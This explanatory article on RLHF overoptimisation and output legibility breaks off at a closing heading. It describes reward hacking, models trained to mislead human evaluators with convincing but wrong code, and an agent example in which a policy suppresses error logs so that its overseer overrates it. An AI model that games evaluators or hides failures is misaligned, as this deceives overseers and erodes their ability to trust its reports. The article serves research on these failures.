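# Selecting AI outputs that overseers find easy to judge, and the effect on their true quality

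## What does it mean for an output to be easy to judge?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text, which gives it fluency and a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions well. To improve its answers, they have the model produce some, have an overseer (a person or a model) judge them, and adjust the model so that the answers the overseer judges best become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. An output's true quality is how good it is by the standard the overseer is trying to apply, for instance whether a program works.

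Overseers find some outputs much easier to judge than others. An overseer may need a day to check a correct proof that skips six steps, but only a minute if every step is written out. True quality affects training only through the overseer's judgement, so any feature of an output that sways that judgement can change what the policy learns to write.

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that finds the first occurrence of a value in a sorted list. The policy writes four programs, A, B, C and D. A reviewer has ten minutes to check each one and estimates the probability that it is correct: 55% for C, 45% for D, 40% for A and 2% for B. Only B and D are correct.

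### How judgements train a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) calls the dominant way of aligning language models with what users intend. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking K outputs gives K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking the four programs above gives six, such as C over D and C over A.

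People are too slow and too expensive to score every output in a long training run. A second model, the reward model, learns to score in their place. It assigns a number $r(x,y)$ to output $y$ for prompt $x$, and its training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the output the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the rater prefers that output. True quality appears nowhere in the formula. From the reviewer's six comparisons, the reward model learns that C is the best of the four programs.

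In the last step the policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a charge for moving away from the starting model, so that the policy's reward became

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the output's probability under the current policy, $\pi_0$ is its probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If training has made an answer a hundred times likelier, the penalty is about $4.6\beta$. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, so the penalty is called a KL penalty. It is used because a reward model is most reliable on outputs like those it learned from. This precaution is sensible but not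 guaranteed to work. *Pessimism's Paradox*, a 2026 study of reasoning models, found that a more conservative first stage of training can make exploitation of the reward worse in a later stage.

RLHF improves models. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%), so at least part of the gain was in true quality.

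Best-of-n is a simpler alternative that leaves the policy unchanged, samples n outputs, and keeps the one the judge scores highest. With n = 4 and a reward model that copies the reviewer faithfully, the user in the example receives program C, which does not work. Increasing n increases the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the procedure selects for a high score. Measured by KL divergence, this pressure is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 0.6 for four samples and 10 for 60,000.

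### When the score rises and quality falls

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that when a model is optimised against a reward model, the reward model's score almost always improves, while quality by the true standard improves for a while and then often declines. This is overoptimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Lambert, in slides for a course on RLHF, describes training runs that look healthy because the reward keeps climbing, while scores on downstream tasks peak and then decline.

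*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of the mechanism. A policy has three possible answers with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because the third answer has an irrelevant feature that the model overvalues. The score looks informative on ordinary samples because they are nearly always the first or second answer, and it ranks those two correctly. Applying best-of-n to these numbers gives an expected quality of 0.74 with one sample, 0.84 with four and 0.47 with a hundred. A batch of a hundred usually includes the third answer, which is selected whenever it appears because it has the highest score. The expected score still rises, from 0.55 to 0.61 to 0.64.

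Researchers had often seen this effect in real systems, but human labels cost too much for careful measurement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around the cost by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, smaller proxy reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

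$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (a different $\beta$ from the one above) depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it held. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. The KL penalty did less than one might hope: it acted much like stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

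Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. If this rate holds exactly and K is not the limiting term, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It also reports that retraining on fresh feedback slows the decline, with smaller gains each round.

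The gold standard in both Gao's and Aouad's experiments is itself a model. The experiments therefore measure the gap between a reward model and the model that taught it, but not the gap between the teacher's labels and true quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that raters may choose options that only appear to match their intent, and cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More comparisons from the same reviewer would not bring the labels closer to true quality, because a model that copied her judgement perfectly would still rank program C first.

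*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose answers can be checked for correctness. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33. An index of how lawyerly the answers looked rose over the same steps. On a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong after training, and 4 went from wrong to right.

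Selecting on an inaccurate score does not always lower true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score equal to true quality plus a constant is wrong for every output but still ranks them all correctly, so selecting on it does no harm however large n becomes. The effect on quality depends on whether the errors favour the outputs that optimisation finds.

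### Accurate, confident, approving, familiar

"Easy to judge" can mean at least four things. The overseer may judge the output accurately, judge it confidently, approve of it, or find it familiar. Approving here means putting the chance that the output is correct above 50%. These often occur together, so people confuse them, but each can occur alone, as the four programs are built to show.

| Program | Works? | Her estimate | Accurate verdict | Confident | Approves | Familiar |
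|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recursive, in a style she never uses | No | 40% | Yes | No | No | No |
| B: jumps through the list in powers of two | Yes | 2% | No | Yes | No | No |
| C: tangled nested loops that pass her tests | No | 55% | No | No | Yes | No |
| D: textbook binary search | Yes | 45% | No | No | No | Yes |

She vaguely suspects that A mishandles an empty list, and she is right. She is sure that B runs past the end of the list, but she is wrong because she missed the line that prevents it. She recognises D at once but can't tell whether its upper boundary is off by one, and she leans towards the wrong answer.

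One accurate verdict may be luck, as it nearly was with A. The useful property is legibility, the degree to which an overseer can correctly tell whether an output is right, which can be judged only over many outputs. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) formalize this as checkability in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Checkability requires first that the policy's answers are correct and the verifier accepts them, and second that the verifier rejects every wrong answer that any model of the same class could produce to fool it. They call the verifier's score convincingness, whether or not the answer is right. Program C, for example, is fairly convincing to the reviewer but not legible to her.

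An overseer's confidence is calibrated if judgements made with 80% confidence turn out right 80% of the time. A calibrated overseer can still be useless: if half the programs in a pile work, a reviewer who answers "50%" for every program is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good one from a bad one. RLHF discards much of what raters could convey about their confidence. It records C's narrow win over D in the same form as C's enormous win over B, and Hahami and colleagues note that treating a preference of 0.51 like one of 0.99 makes the reward model less calibrated.

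In experiments with human evaluators, approval and correctness do not always rise together. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave experienced Python programmers up to ten minutes to judge each model-written program. After RLHF, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. In one pair of wrong programs, the earlier model's version was divided into clear parts, and evaluators could easily locate the error. The trained model's version used complicated nested loops and passed every test the evaluators wrote, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. On reading-comprehension questions, the model trained this way learned to pick right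 answers without learning to explain them, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure".

Familiarity can help judges evaluate outputs accurately. Kirchner and colleagues found that when they trained a model on grade-school mathematics only for correct answers, its solutions became very different from human-written ones, and people short of time found them hard to evaluate. But familiarity also sways judges' preferences directly, which can influence training even when their judgments become no more accurate. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that GPT-4, when acting as a judge, tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to respond as it does.

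### Where ease of judging enters the pipeline

The most explicit way to select for outputs that are easy to judge is to reward them for being checkable. Kirchner and colleagues do this in their prover-verifier games, where a small verifier's acceptance counts towards the reward. They also reward correctness against known answers, so the training is meant to produce accurate outputs.

Developers can also lower the score of any output about which the reward model is uncertain. Coste and colleagues do so by training several reward models and penalising outputs that the models score differently. This selects for agreement among the models, which is only a rough measure of confidence because they may share the same mistakes.

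Some selection happens before any reward model exists, when comparisons that raters disagree about are dropped from the data. Such disagreement is common. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a public set of more than 40,000 comparisons, Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per pair on a scale from −3 to 3, kept the three closest together, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports dropping 15% of samples because annotators reached no consensus. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) finds that most disagreement comes from causes such as underspecified tasks and differences in response style, rather than random noise. Dropping these pairs therefore removes particular kinds of question, and the reward model has to extrapolate when the policy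 is given such questions. It is hard to tell how common the practice is among leading developers, because their data filtering is poorly described in the public documentation of the six model families that *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed.

The last factor is the raters' own tastes. People with little time favour answers they can understand quickly, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Lambert also notes that confident-sounding answers can score well without being more helpful. Some preferences come from the instructions raters are given. Wang and colleagues asked their code raters to consider whether a program had enough comments to be readable, and Ouyang and colleagues told theirs to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. A reward model learns all of these preferences together and cannot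 separate readability from correctness.

### Two worries and a hope

One worry is that checkable answers displace correct ones. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of a sorting program that is highly efficient but very hard to read. They use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy lost by training for checkability as well as correctness. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that training for both improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. In the programming example, a policy that learned to spare the reviewer effort would stop writing programs like B, even though B works.

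The other worry is that safe, bland answers displace good ones, because an overseer finds little to doubt in an answer that makes few commitments. Ouyang and colleagues saw InstructGPT give long hedging answers to simple questions. When they instructed it to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, it tended to be truthful but uninformative. These observations are suggestive at most, since they don't show that ease of judging caused the hedging.

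A counterargument to both is the hope that checkable answers will keep training aimed at correct answers. If an overseer can reliably tell right from wrong, a wrong answer cannot earn reward by looking right, so further optimisation has to target true quality. In the same mathematics experiment, OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when they assessed solutions from the model trained only for correctness, which is some reason to want checkable answers. But the argument needs an accurate overseer. Making the reviewer more confident, or the programs more familiar to her, would not by itself stop C from winning.

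## What does theory predict when outputs are selected by imperfect judgement?

The effect of selection depends on how overseers misjudge outputs. Their errors may be random. They may give credit for polish, which a policy can readily add. Or they may see only part of what the policy did. Each case has a simple mathematical model, and their predictions differ even on whether selection favours outputs that are easy to judge.

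### Random errors

Suppose the score that an overseer gives an output is

$$U = V + X$$

where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the overseer's error. Let quality vary between outputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the error average zero whatever the quality. The error has variance 0.25 for outputs that are easy to judge and variance 1 for outputs that are hard to judge. "Easy" here means that the overseer judges accurately, whether or not the overseer feels sure. Both kinds of output are equally good on average.

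If $V$ and $X$ follow normal distributions (bell curves), an output with score $U$ has expected quality

$$E[V \mid U] = \frac{U}{1 + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

An output's expected quality is 0.8 times its score if it is easy to judge and 0.5 times its score if it is hard to judge. A high score reflects both quality and luck, and luck explains more of it when the judging is noisy. A hard-to-judge output that scores 2.4 therefore has an expected quality of 1.2, while an easy-to-judge output that scores 1.9 has an expected quality of 1.52. An overseer who chooses the higher-scoring output is probably choosing the worse one.

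The bias grows with optimisation pressure. If half the outputs in a large pool are easy to judge and half are hard, about 82% of the top-scoring 1% are hard to judge, because noisy judging produces more extreme scores. The selected outputs have an average score of 3.5 but an average quality of only 1.92. Their average quality would be 1.88 if every output in the pool were hard to judge, so the easy half contributes almost nothing. Ranking by expected quality instead, which corrects for noise, makes about 82% of the selected outputs easy to judge and raises their average quality to 2.21.

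*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes how decision analysts who choose the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, because it will turn out to be worth less than estimated. This happens even if each estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. According to a 2007 correction, if the true values are one unit apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error.) At three units apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

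Their Bayesian remedy is to combine each estimate with what one knew about such options beforehand, then rank the options by the result. The factors 0.8 and 0.5 make this adjustment. It removes only the expected overestimate, so it doesn't justify the extra deductions for uncertainty that some training methods make.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that some bias remains after this correction if the assumed distribution of true values is wrong. If quality in the example had a variance of 0.25 instead of the assumed 1, the hard-to-judge output scoring 2.4 would have an expected quality of 0.48, but the correction would still put it at 1.2.

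A mistake about the size of the errors does more damage, because it can change which output is chosen. An overseer who wrongly believes that the hard-to-judge output is easy to judge will multiply 2.4 by 0.8, get 1.92, and choose it after all. The reviewer in the programming example made the same mistake about program B, which she rejected with great confidence but no justification. If developers estimate the noise from how sure the overseer feels, the correction will favour outputs that seem easy to judge, which may not be the ones the overseer judges accurately.

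The example also assumed that the two kinds of output are equally good on average. If hard-to-judge outputs are better by $m$ on average, the hard-to-judge output scoring 2.4 has an expected quality of $1.2 + 0.5m$, which exceeds the easy-to-judge output's 1.52 once $m$ is above 0.64. This seems a realistic worry in fields where the best work is also the most unusual. Even with equal averages, the preference for easy outputs reverses when every candidate looks poor. At a score of −1, an easy-to-judge output has an expected quality of −0.8 and a hard-to-judge one −0.5, because a bad score is weaker evidence of low quality when the output is hard to judge.

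RLHF makes part of the noise correction automatically. Suppose two pairs of programs have the same gap in true quality, but raters choose the better program 90% of the time in the pair that is easy to judge and 60% in the hard one. A reward model that fits these frequencies gives the better program a lead of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ in the easy pair and $\log 1.5 \approx 0.4$ in the hard pair. Random disagreement among raters therefore shrinks the reward for quality that is hard to see. But nothing in the training formula shrinks the reward model's own errors, which come from having too few similar outputs in its training data.

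### When huge errors are not rare

When errors in judgement are normally distributed, stronger selection keeps improving true quality, but with diminishing returns. This result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$, and light-tailed otherwise. If that probability is $1/x^3$, values above 20 are only eight times rarer than values above 10, whereas for a standard normal distribution they are about $10^{65}$ times rarer.

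Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out what heavy tails do to selection. When quality and error are both normal, a very high score usually means that both were high. When the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, a very high score usually means one enormous error on an output of ordinary quality. They prove that if error and quality are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, then

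$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid V + X \geq t] = E[V]$$

If errors in judgement are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavy tails, the average quality of accepted outputs returns to the average of the whole pool as the threshold for acceptance rises. Extremely strict selection is then no better than choosing at random, a result called catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are independent of quality but have sufficiently light tails, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted outputs provably grows without bound.

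A KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed scores. Suppose the chance that an output scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy can leave 99% of its behaviour unchanged and draw the remaining 1% from outputs that score above 1,000. This raises its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.15. Drawing one output in 100,000 from those that score above a million gives the same gain with a divergence of only 0.0003. Nearly all the outputs are the same as before, so true quality hardly changes. If scores were normally distributed, shifting 1% of the outputs to scores above 1,000 would require a divergence of about 5,000, which any sensible penalty would prevent.

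Capping the reward removes the danger, but it has a drawback where the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses if its reward were capped.

It isn't clear that current reward models have this problem. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones on 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 outputs from a chat model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, though one set of plots was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13, and would raise average reward by less than 0.03. A more powerful search might find something worse.

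Even when errors have light tails, however, selection can lower quality if the errors are related to quality. Independent light-tailed errors could not have caused the decline in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that outputs which exploit a reward model's flaws also tend to be worse.

Their paper has a small example of such a relationship, in a footnote, that bears directly on legibility. Quality again has mean 0 and variance 1. The overseer judges exceptional outputs perfectly, meaning those with quality above 1 or below −1, but judges ordinary outputs with an error of variance 4. Every error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Now accept only outputs that score above 6. An exceptional output needs a true quality of 6 to pass, which happens about once in a billion outputs. An ordinary output needs only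 luck, and about one output in 800 is an ordinary one with enough of it. The accepted outputs are therefore almost all ordinary, and raising the threshold further never brings their average quality above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because outputs at the top of the ordinary range need the least luck.)

If the overseer had judged every output with that same large error, expected quality would be a fifth of the score and would keep rising with it. Judging the best outputs perfectly therefore made extreme selection worse, because error could no longer raise their scores but could still raise the scores of ordinary outputs. This is a reason to take seriously the second half of the definition of checkability, which concerns rejecting wrong answers. Training a policy to write its good answers legibly does little if its mediocre answers can still score well by chance.

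### Effort spent on being judged well

Random errors don't depend on what the policy does. But training changes the policy in response to the score, and raising the score may require giving up some quality.

Economists study the same problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, model a worker whose job has several parts, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Paying for the measured parts draws effort away from the rest. The usual illustration is a teacher who is paid for test results and stops teaching whatever the test leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a strong incentive on an incomplete measure can be worse than no incentive, and they use this to explain why firms pay fixed wages even when good objective measures exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

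In a simplified model, the policy divides one unit of effort between substance $s$ and presentation $p$, so $s + p = 1$. True quality is $s$. The effort might represent a fixed answer length or the limited capacity of a small model.

Suppose first that the overseer gives credit for presentation itself, with a score of $0.5s + p$. Moving effort from substance to presentation always raises the score, because each unit of presentation adds twice as much. A fully optimised policy therefore sets $p = 1$, which gives the maximum score of 1 and a true quality of zero. It would do the same if the weight on substance were 0.99, but at 1.01 it would put all its effort into substance. A slight error in how the overseer weighs substance against presentation can therefore have a very large effect when the policy is free to shift all its effort in response.

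Incomplete optimisation softens this. Let the starting policy put 0.7 of its effort into substance, and subtract a penalty of $k(s - 0.7)^2$ for moving away, as a rough stand-in for the KL penalty. The best choice is now

$$s = 0.7 - \frac{1}{4k}$$

as long as this is not negative. With $k = 0.5$ the policy ends at $s = 0.2$, with $k = 1$ at 0.45, and with a very large $k$ it stays at 0.7. No finite penalty does as well as leaving the policy alone, which is the toy version of a fixed wage. In practice training can also increase the total amount of useful effort, as it seems to have done for InstructGPT, so some optimisation is usually worth having. The model says nothing about how much.

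Suppose instead that the overseer gives no credit for polish and counts only the substance that it can verify. Let the explained share of the substance be $p$, so that the score is

$$s \times p = s(1 - s)$$

The maximum is at $s = 0.5$, where half of the effort goes into explanation and true quality is 0.5, half of what the policy could have achieved. The overseer credits only real quality and underestimates the output, giving it a score of 0.25. Quality is lost because effort that could have improved the output goes into convincing the overseer of its quality.

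The price depends on the overseer's skill. Suppose the overseer can verify a share $q$ of the substance unaided and needs explanation only for the rest, so the score is $s\,(q + (1-q)p)$. The policy then puts

$$p = \frac{1 - 2q}{2(1 - q)}$$

of its effort into explanation, or none if $q$ is at least one half. An overseer who can verify a quarter of the substance unaided gets a policy that spends a third of its effort on explanation, and true quality rises from 0.5 to 0.67. With an overseer who can verify half of it, the policy stops explaining altogether. A weak overseer is thus expensive even when it never accepts anything false.

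Evidence from the previous section fits both versions of the score. Wen and colleagues found that approval rose without the programs getting better, as we would expect if presentation earned credit of its own. The legibility tax in OpenAI's experiment looks like quality lost to explanation.

Two assumptions are questionable. The first is that substance and explanation compete for the same effort. If a policy can explain its answer without putting less effort into finding it, the conflict disappears. The second is that explanation has no value of its own. A student who asks for a proof wants to understand it, and a team that must maintain a program wants to be able to read it. For them, true quality may be something like $s \times p$, and then the policy that maximises it doesn't sacrifice any quality.

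### Work the overseer cannot see

AI agents run commands, read web pages and edit files, and the overseer may see only a log or a closing message. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when the policy has access to everything that happens and the overseer has access to only part of it.

Let $\tau$ be one complete run of the agent and $G(\tau)$ its true value. The overseer sees an observation $O(\tau)$, such as a log, and has a belief $B$ about which runs might lie behind it. The value that the overseer assigns to the run is its average value under that belief:

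$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = E_{\tau' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(\tau))}\big[G(\tau')\big]$$

When comparing two runs, the overseer picks the one with the higher $G_{\text{obs}}$ more often, with probabilities given by the same $\sigma$ formula that reward models use. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to an irrelevant constant, so it selects the policy whose runs look best on average. Let $J$ be a policy's average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent value.

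A run's overestimation error is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which $G$ exceeds $G_{\text{obs}}$, or zero. Averaging over a policy's runs gives $\bar{E}^+$ for overestimation and $\bar{E}^-$ for underestimation. Lang and colleagues then define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* is a higher $\bar{E}^+$ together with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. The policy looks better, and the overseer overestimates it more.
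- *Overjustification* is a lower $\bar{E}^-$ together with a lower $J$. The overseer underestimates the policy less, but the policy is worse.

The definition of deceptive inflation refers only to errors and scores, so a policy can meet it without any intention to deceive. Informing the overseer is usually good, but overjustification is a failure because it does so at the expense of other work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor on last week's work, when fifteen minutes would have been enough. The advisor is better informed, but the two of them have no time left to plan what comes next.

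Their main theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the overseer sees. If one policy is truly best but does not look best, and another looks best but is not truly best, then the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first.

The reason is short. For any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

The best-looking policy has a higher apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower true value $J$ than the truly best policy, so its gap $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. This gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the best-looking policy must produce more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with the higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with the lower true value is called overjustification.

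This assumes that RLHF has as many comparisons as it needs, that the overseer's choices follow the $\sigma$ formula exactly, and that the overseer does not know which policy produced the runs. Lang and colleagues say that the formula is false of real people but call it an optimistic assumption, since real mistakes would probably make matters worse. The third assumption is more interesting, because an ideal reasoner who knew the policy's habits would interpret missing information correctly, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$. The problem arises when the overseer's beliefs do not keep up with changes in the policy.

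In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, a software package. The total is 11 if this succeeds and −4 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The overseer would dislike this and value the run at −5. If only the driver appears in the log, the overseer cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

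Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and the overseer thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure. The overseer then values a silent log at −2, the average of 1 for a success and −5 for a hidden failure, and correctly values an open failure at −4. Hiding a failure therefore lowers its true value by one point but raises the overseer's estimate by two. The first two columns of figures below give the averages for each policy.

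| After installing the driver | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value (10% success, 90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If installing CUDA succeeds half the time, the agent should install it and log any errors. RLHF instead selects the policy that hides errors, because the overseer judges that policy to be worth 4.5. The overseer overestimates its value by 1.5 on average, which makes it a case of deceptive inflation. Logging errors would look better to the overseer only if their suspicion exceeded 5/6.

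A suspicious overseer can also lead RLHF to the wrong policy, as the last two columns show. The installation now succeeds only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the driver. But stopping produces a silent log, and the overseer is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. RLHF therefore selects an open attempt because it proves that the agent has hidden nothing, even though the attempt will probably fail and choosing it lowers true value by 3.5. This error is called overjustification. Lang and colleagues show that when the chance of success is above zero but below a third, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right policy. Stopping always looks worse than a hidden attempt, because a hidden attempt produces the same silent log if it fails and a visible success if it works.

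The same terms apply to the effort model. The policy that puts half its effort into explanation is overjustifying, because it has lower true quality than the policy that puts all its effort into substance, and the overseer underestimates its quality by less. The policy that puts all its effort into presentation meets both definitions.

### Taking the overseer's beliefs into account

If overseers' feedback is wrong because of what they believe, a developer who knew those beliefs could reinterpret the feedback. For example, a developer who knows that the rater thought the robotic hand was grasping the ball, when the hand was only hovering in front of it, can treat the approval as evidence that grasping is good, but not that hovering is.

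Lang and colleagues ask what a developer could learn from feedback if they knew the overseer's beliefs exactly. The developer could then recover the true values, except that feedback cannot distinguish between two sets of values that have the same average under the overseer's beliefs for every possible observation. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so feedback fixes only the average value of those two outcomes. A learner could wrongly give a huge value to success with errors suppressed and still match every comparison.

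Lang and colleagues ran simulations with an artificial overseer in four settings, and ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all of them. A version that took the overseer's beliefs into account chose the right policy in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck because ambiguity remained. They also prove that where no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the overseer's beliefs cause only small mistakes about values. A real overseer's beliefs are much harder to specify than those of an artificial one with a handful of possible runs.

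Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to make the idea more realistic. People don't hold probabilities over entire sequences of events, so Lang and Forré describe a belief as a list of features that the overseer thinks are present, each with a strength. The overseer's verdict is the sum of these strengths, each weighted by how much the overseer likes the feature. They prove that the feedback can reveal the correct values if the overseer's beliefs across many observations are varied enough. In particular, the overseer can often miss a fault, but must notice every kind of fault that matters at least some of the time.

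The developer can replace an exact model of the overseer with a richer model from which a linear transformation could recover the overseer's features and beliefs. Lang and Forré propose to obtain one from a large AI model. The developer would prompt a copy of the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version, and learn weights on its internal features that predict the human's verdicts. The developer would then apply the same weights to the full model's representation of what really happened. Lang and Forré call imitating human beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal, and they have not tested it.

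Feedback also depends on what overseers believe the policy can do, even when they see everything. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a labeller who prefers the start of a route because an optimal agent would continue it well. If the trained agent can't do so, following that preference makes it perform worse. In the paper's human study, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities led to a statistically significant change in their preferences.

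More data would not solve these problems. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, reach a similar conclusion about errors in the learning system's own beliefs. When the system must infer a hidden state, such as a user's goals, they bound the error in the learned reward by separate terms. One term vanishes as comparisons accumulate, but another depends on how wrong the system's model of the hidden state is, and extra comparisons do not remove it.

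### Telling the models apart

The models differ on what happens when someone judges the selected outputs again. If the errors are random, a second, equally skilled overseer should rate the outputs lower, and the drop should be larger for those that are hard to judge. In the opening example, the hard-to-judge output's score should fall from 2.4 to an average of 1.2, and the easy-to-judge output's score from 1.9 to an average of 1.52. Selecting by raw score should also fill the chosen set with hard-to-judge outputs.

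The effort model predicts no such drop, because a similar overseer has similar tastes. Another reviewer who writes the same sort of tests would pass program C too. The outputs should become more polished or include more explanation during training. A thorough check would then distinguish the two versions of the score. It should lower the score if the overseer was giving credit for presentation, and raise it if the overseer was crediting only what it could verify, since the check would find substance that had gone uncredited. Accuracy would still be lower than in a policy trained for correctness alone, and the gap should narrow as overseers become more skilled.

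If the problem is hidden information, showing the overseer the full record should help, but a second opinion or more time with the same log should make little difference. Failures should be concentrated in the parts of the work that the overseer can't see. As the overseer becomes more suspicious, the AI should switch abruptly from hiding failures to doing the work openly or making wasteful displays of honesty. Lang and colleagues found such a switch in their simulations. In the CUDA example, it happened exactly where the theory predicted, and in a similar example about verbose logs, the theory's predictions were correct in all but four of the settings they tried.

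## Does training for checkable answers cost correctness?

In the effort model, if an overseer credits only what it can verify, the policy spends effort on explanation at the expense of substance. Whether this happens in practice depends on whether explaining an answer takes effort away from finding it. Most of the evidence comes from prover-verifier games, in which the policy is a strong model (the prover) that writes solutions and the overseer is a weaker model (the verifier) that judges them.

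### Proof as a game

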